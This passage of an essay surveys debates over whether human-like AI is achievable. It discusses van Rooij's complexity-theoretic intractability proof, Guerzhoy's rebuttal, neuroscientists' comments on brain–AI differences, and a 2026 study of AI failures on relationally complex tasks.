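Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues published a more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, even under ideal conditions.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program of limited length that does slightly better than guessing:

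**chance of human-like behaviour ≥ chance by random guessing + ε**

The margin, ε, may be small, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as the situations become more complicated. The proof shows that a method that always found such a program efficiently could also efficiently solve a large class of notoriously hard problems, called NP, with only a small chance of error. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can do that. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that present AI systems are at best "decoys" that look like human minds but are not.

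Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto published a reply the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He found that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples of people's behaviour could follow any pattern, including patterns designed to be impossible to learn. Real behaviour is much more regular. Anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for the fact that each learning method favours some patterns, which may be the ones human behaviour follows.

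Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, because problems that are intractable in general often have easy instances. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is at least as hard as anything in NP, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. If the assumption were acceptable, similar reasoning would seem to show that no machine could learn to recognise cats.

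The systems of 2026 do not directly refute van Rooij, since she could answer that a machine may excel at mathematics without behaving like a person. But then her theorem would be irrelevant to most forecasts, which concern what machines can do rather than how closely they resemble people.

### What neuroscientists said in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have continued to cite the brain in their forecasts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI would eventually do everything people can, because "the brain is a biological computer". His reasoning supports at most the possibility of such a machine and does not imply a date for it. In The Star's *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025), a cognitive neuroscience researcher replied that brains and AI work differently and worried that people who ignore this could lose the kinds of thinking that lead to breakthroughs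 in science and art. That is a reasonable concern about how people see themselves, but it is not evidence that AI will be less capable, because transformers have done so well despite the differences.

Some of the neuroscientists Quanta Magazine interviewed in April 2025 said that the differences between artificial networks and brains limit what AI can do. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University said that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and thought that adding biological detail would help. His group had found that networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. Matthew Cobb said that the programs "do not understand anything", and that even a maggot knows about the outside world in a way no computer does.

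If Ramaswamy meant that AI could not solve problems that demand long and original reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has shown him wrong. He may have meant only that AI does not reason in the same way as a brain, which may well be right but places no limit on its results. Cobb's claim is harder to test because it depends on what he means by understanding. Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota, a third neuroscientist in the article, described events better when he said that AI researchers were not re-creating human biology but "discovering new routes to intelligence".

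Others have made more specific criticisms, which can be tested on later systems. John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, reports on work by Lukas Fesser, Ada Fang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues at Harvard, who study AI at an institute that also covers neuroscience. They measured how tasks become harder for AI as relational complexity, the number of relationships in a task, grows. The systems they tested often failed when they had to weigh many interacting factors at once, even on tasks that people find fairly simple.

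The study appeared in April 2026, seven months before the Riemann proof, which also required keeping track of very many related facts. But a computer can catch every mistake in a proof written in Lean, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way. Researchers could test whether the weakness persists by giving the newest models the same tasks.
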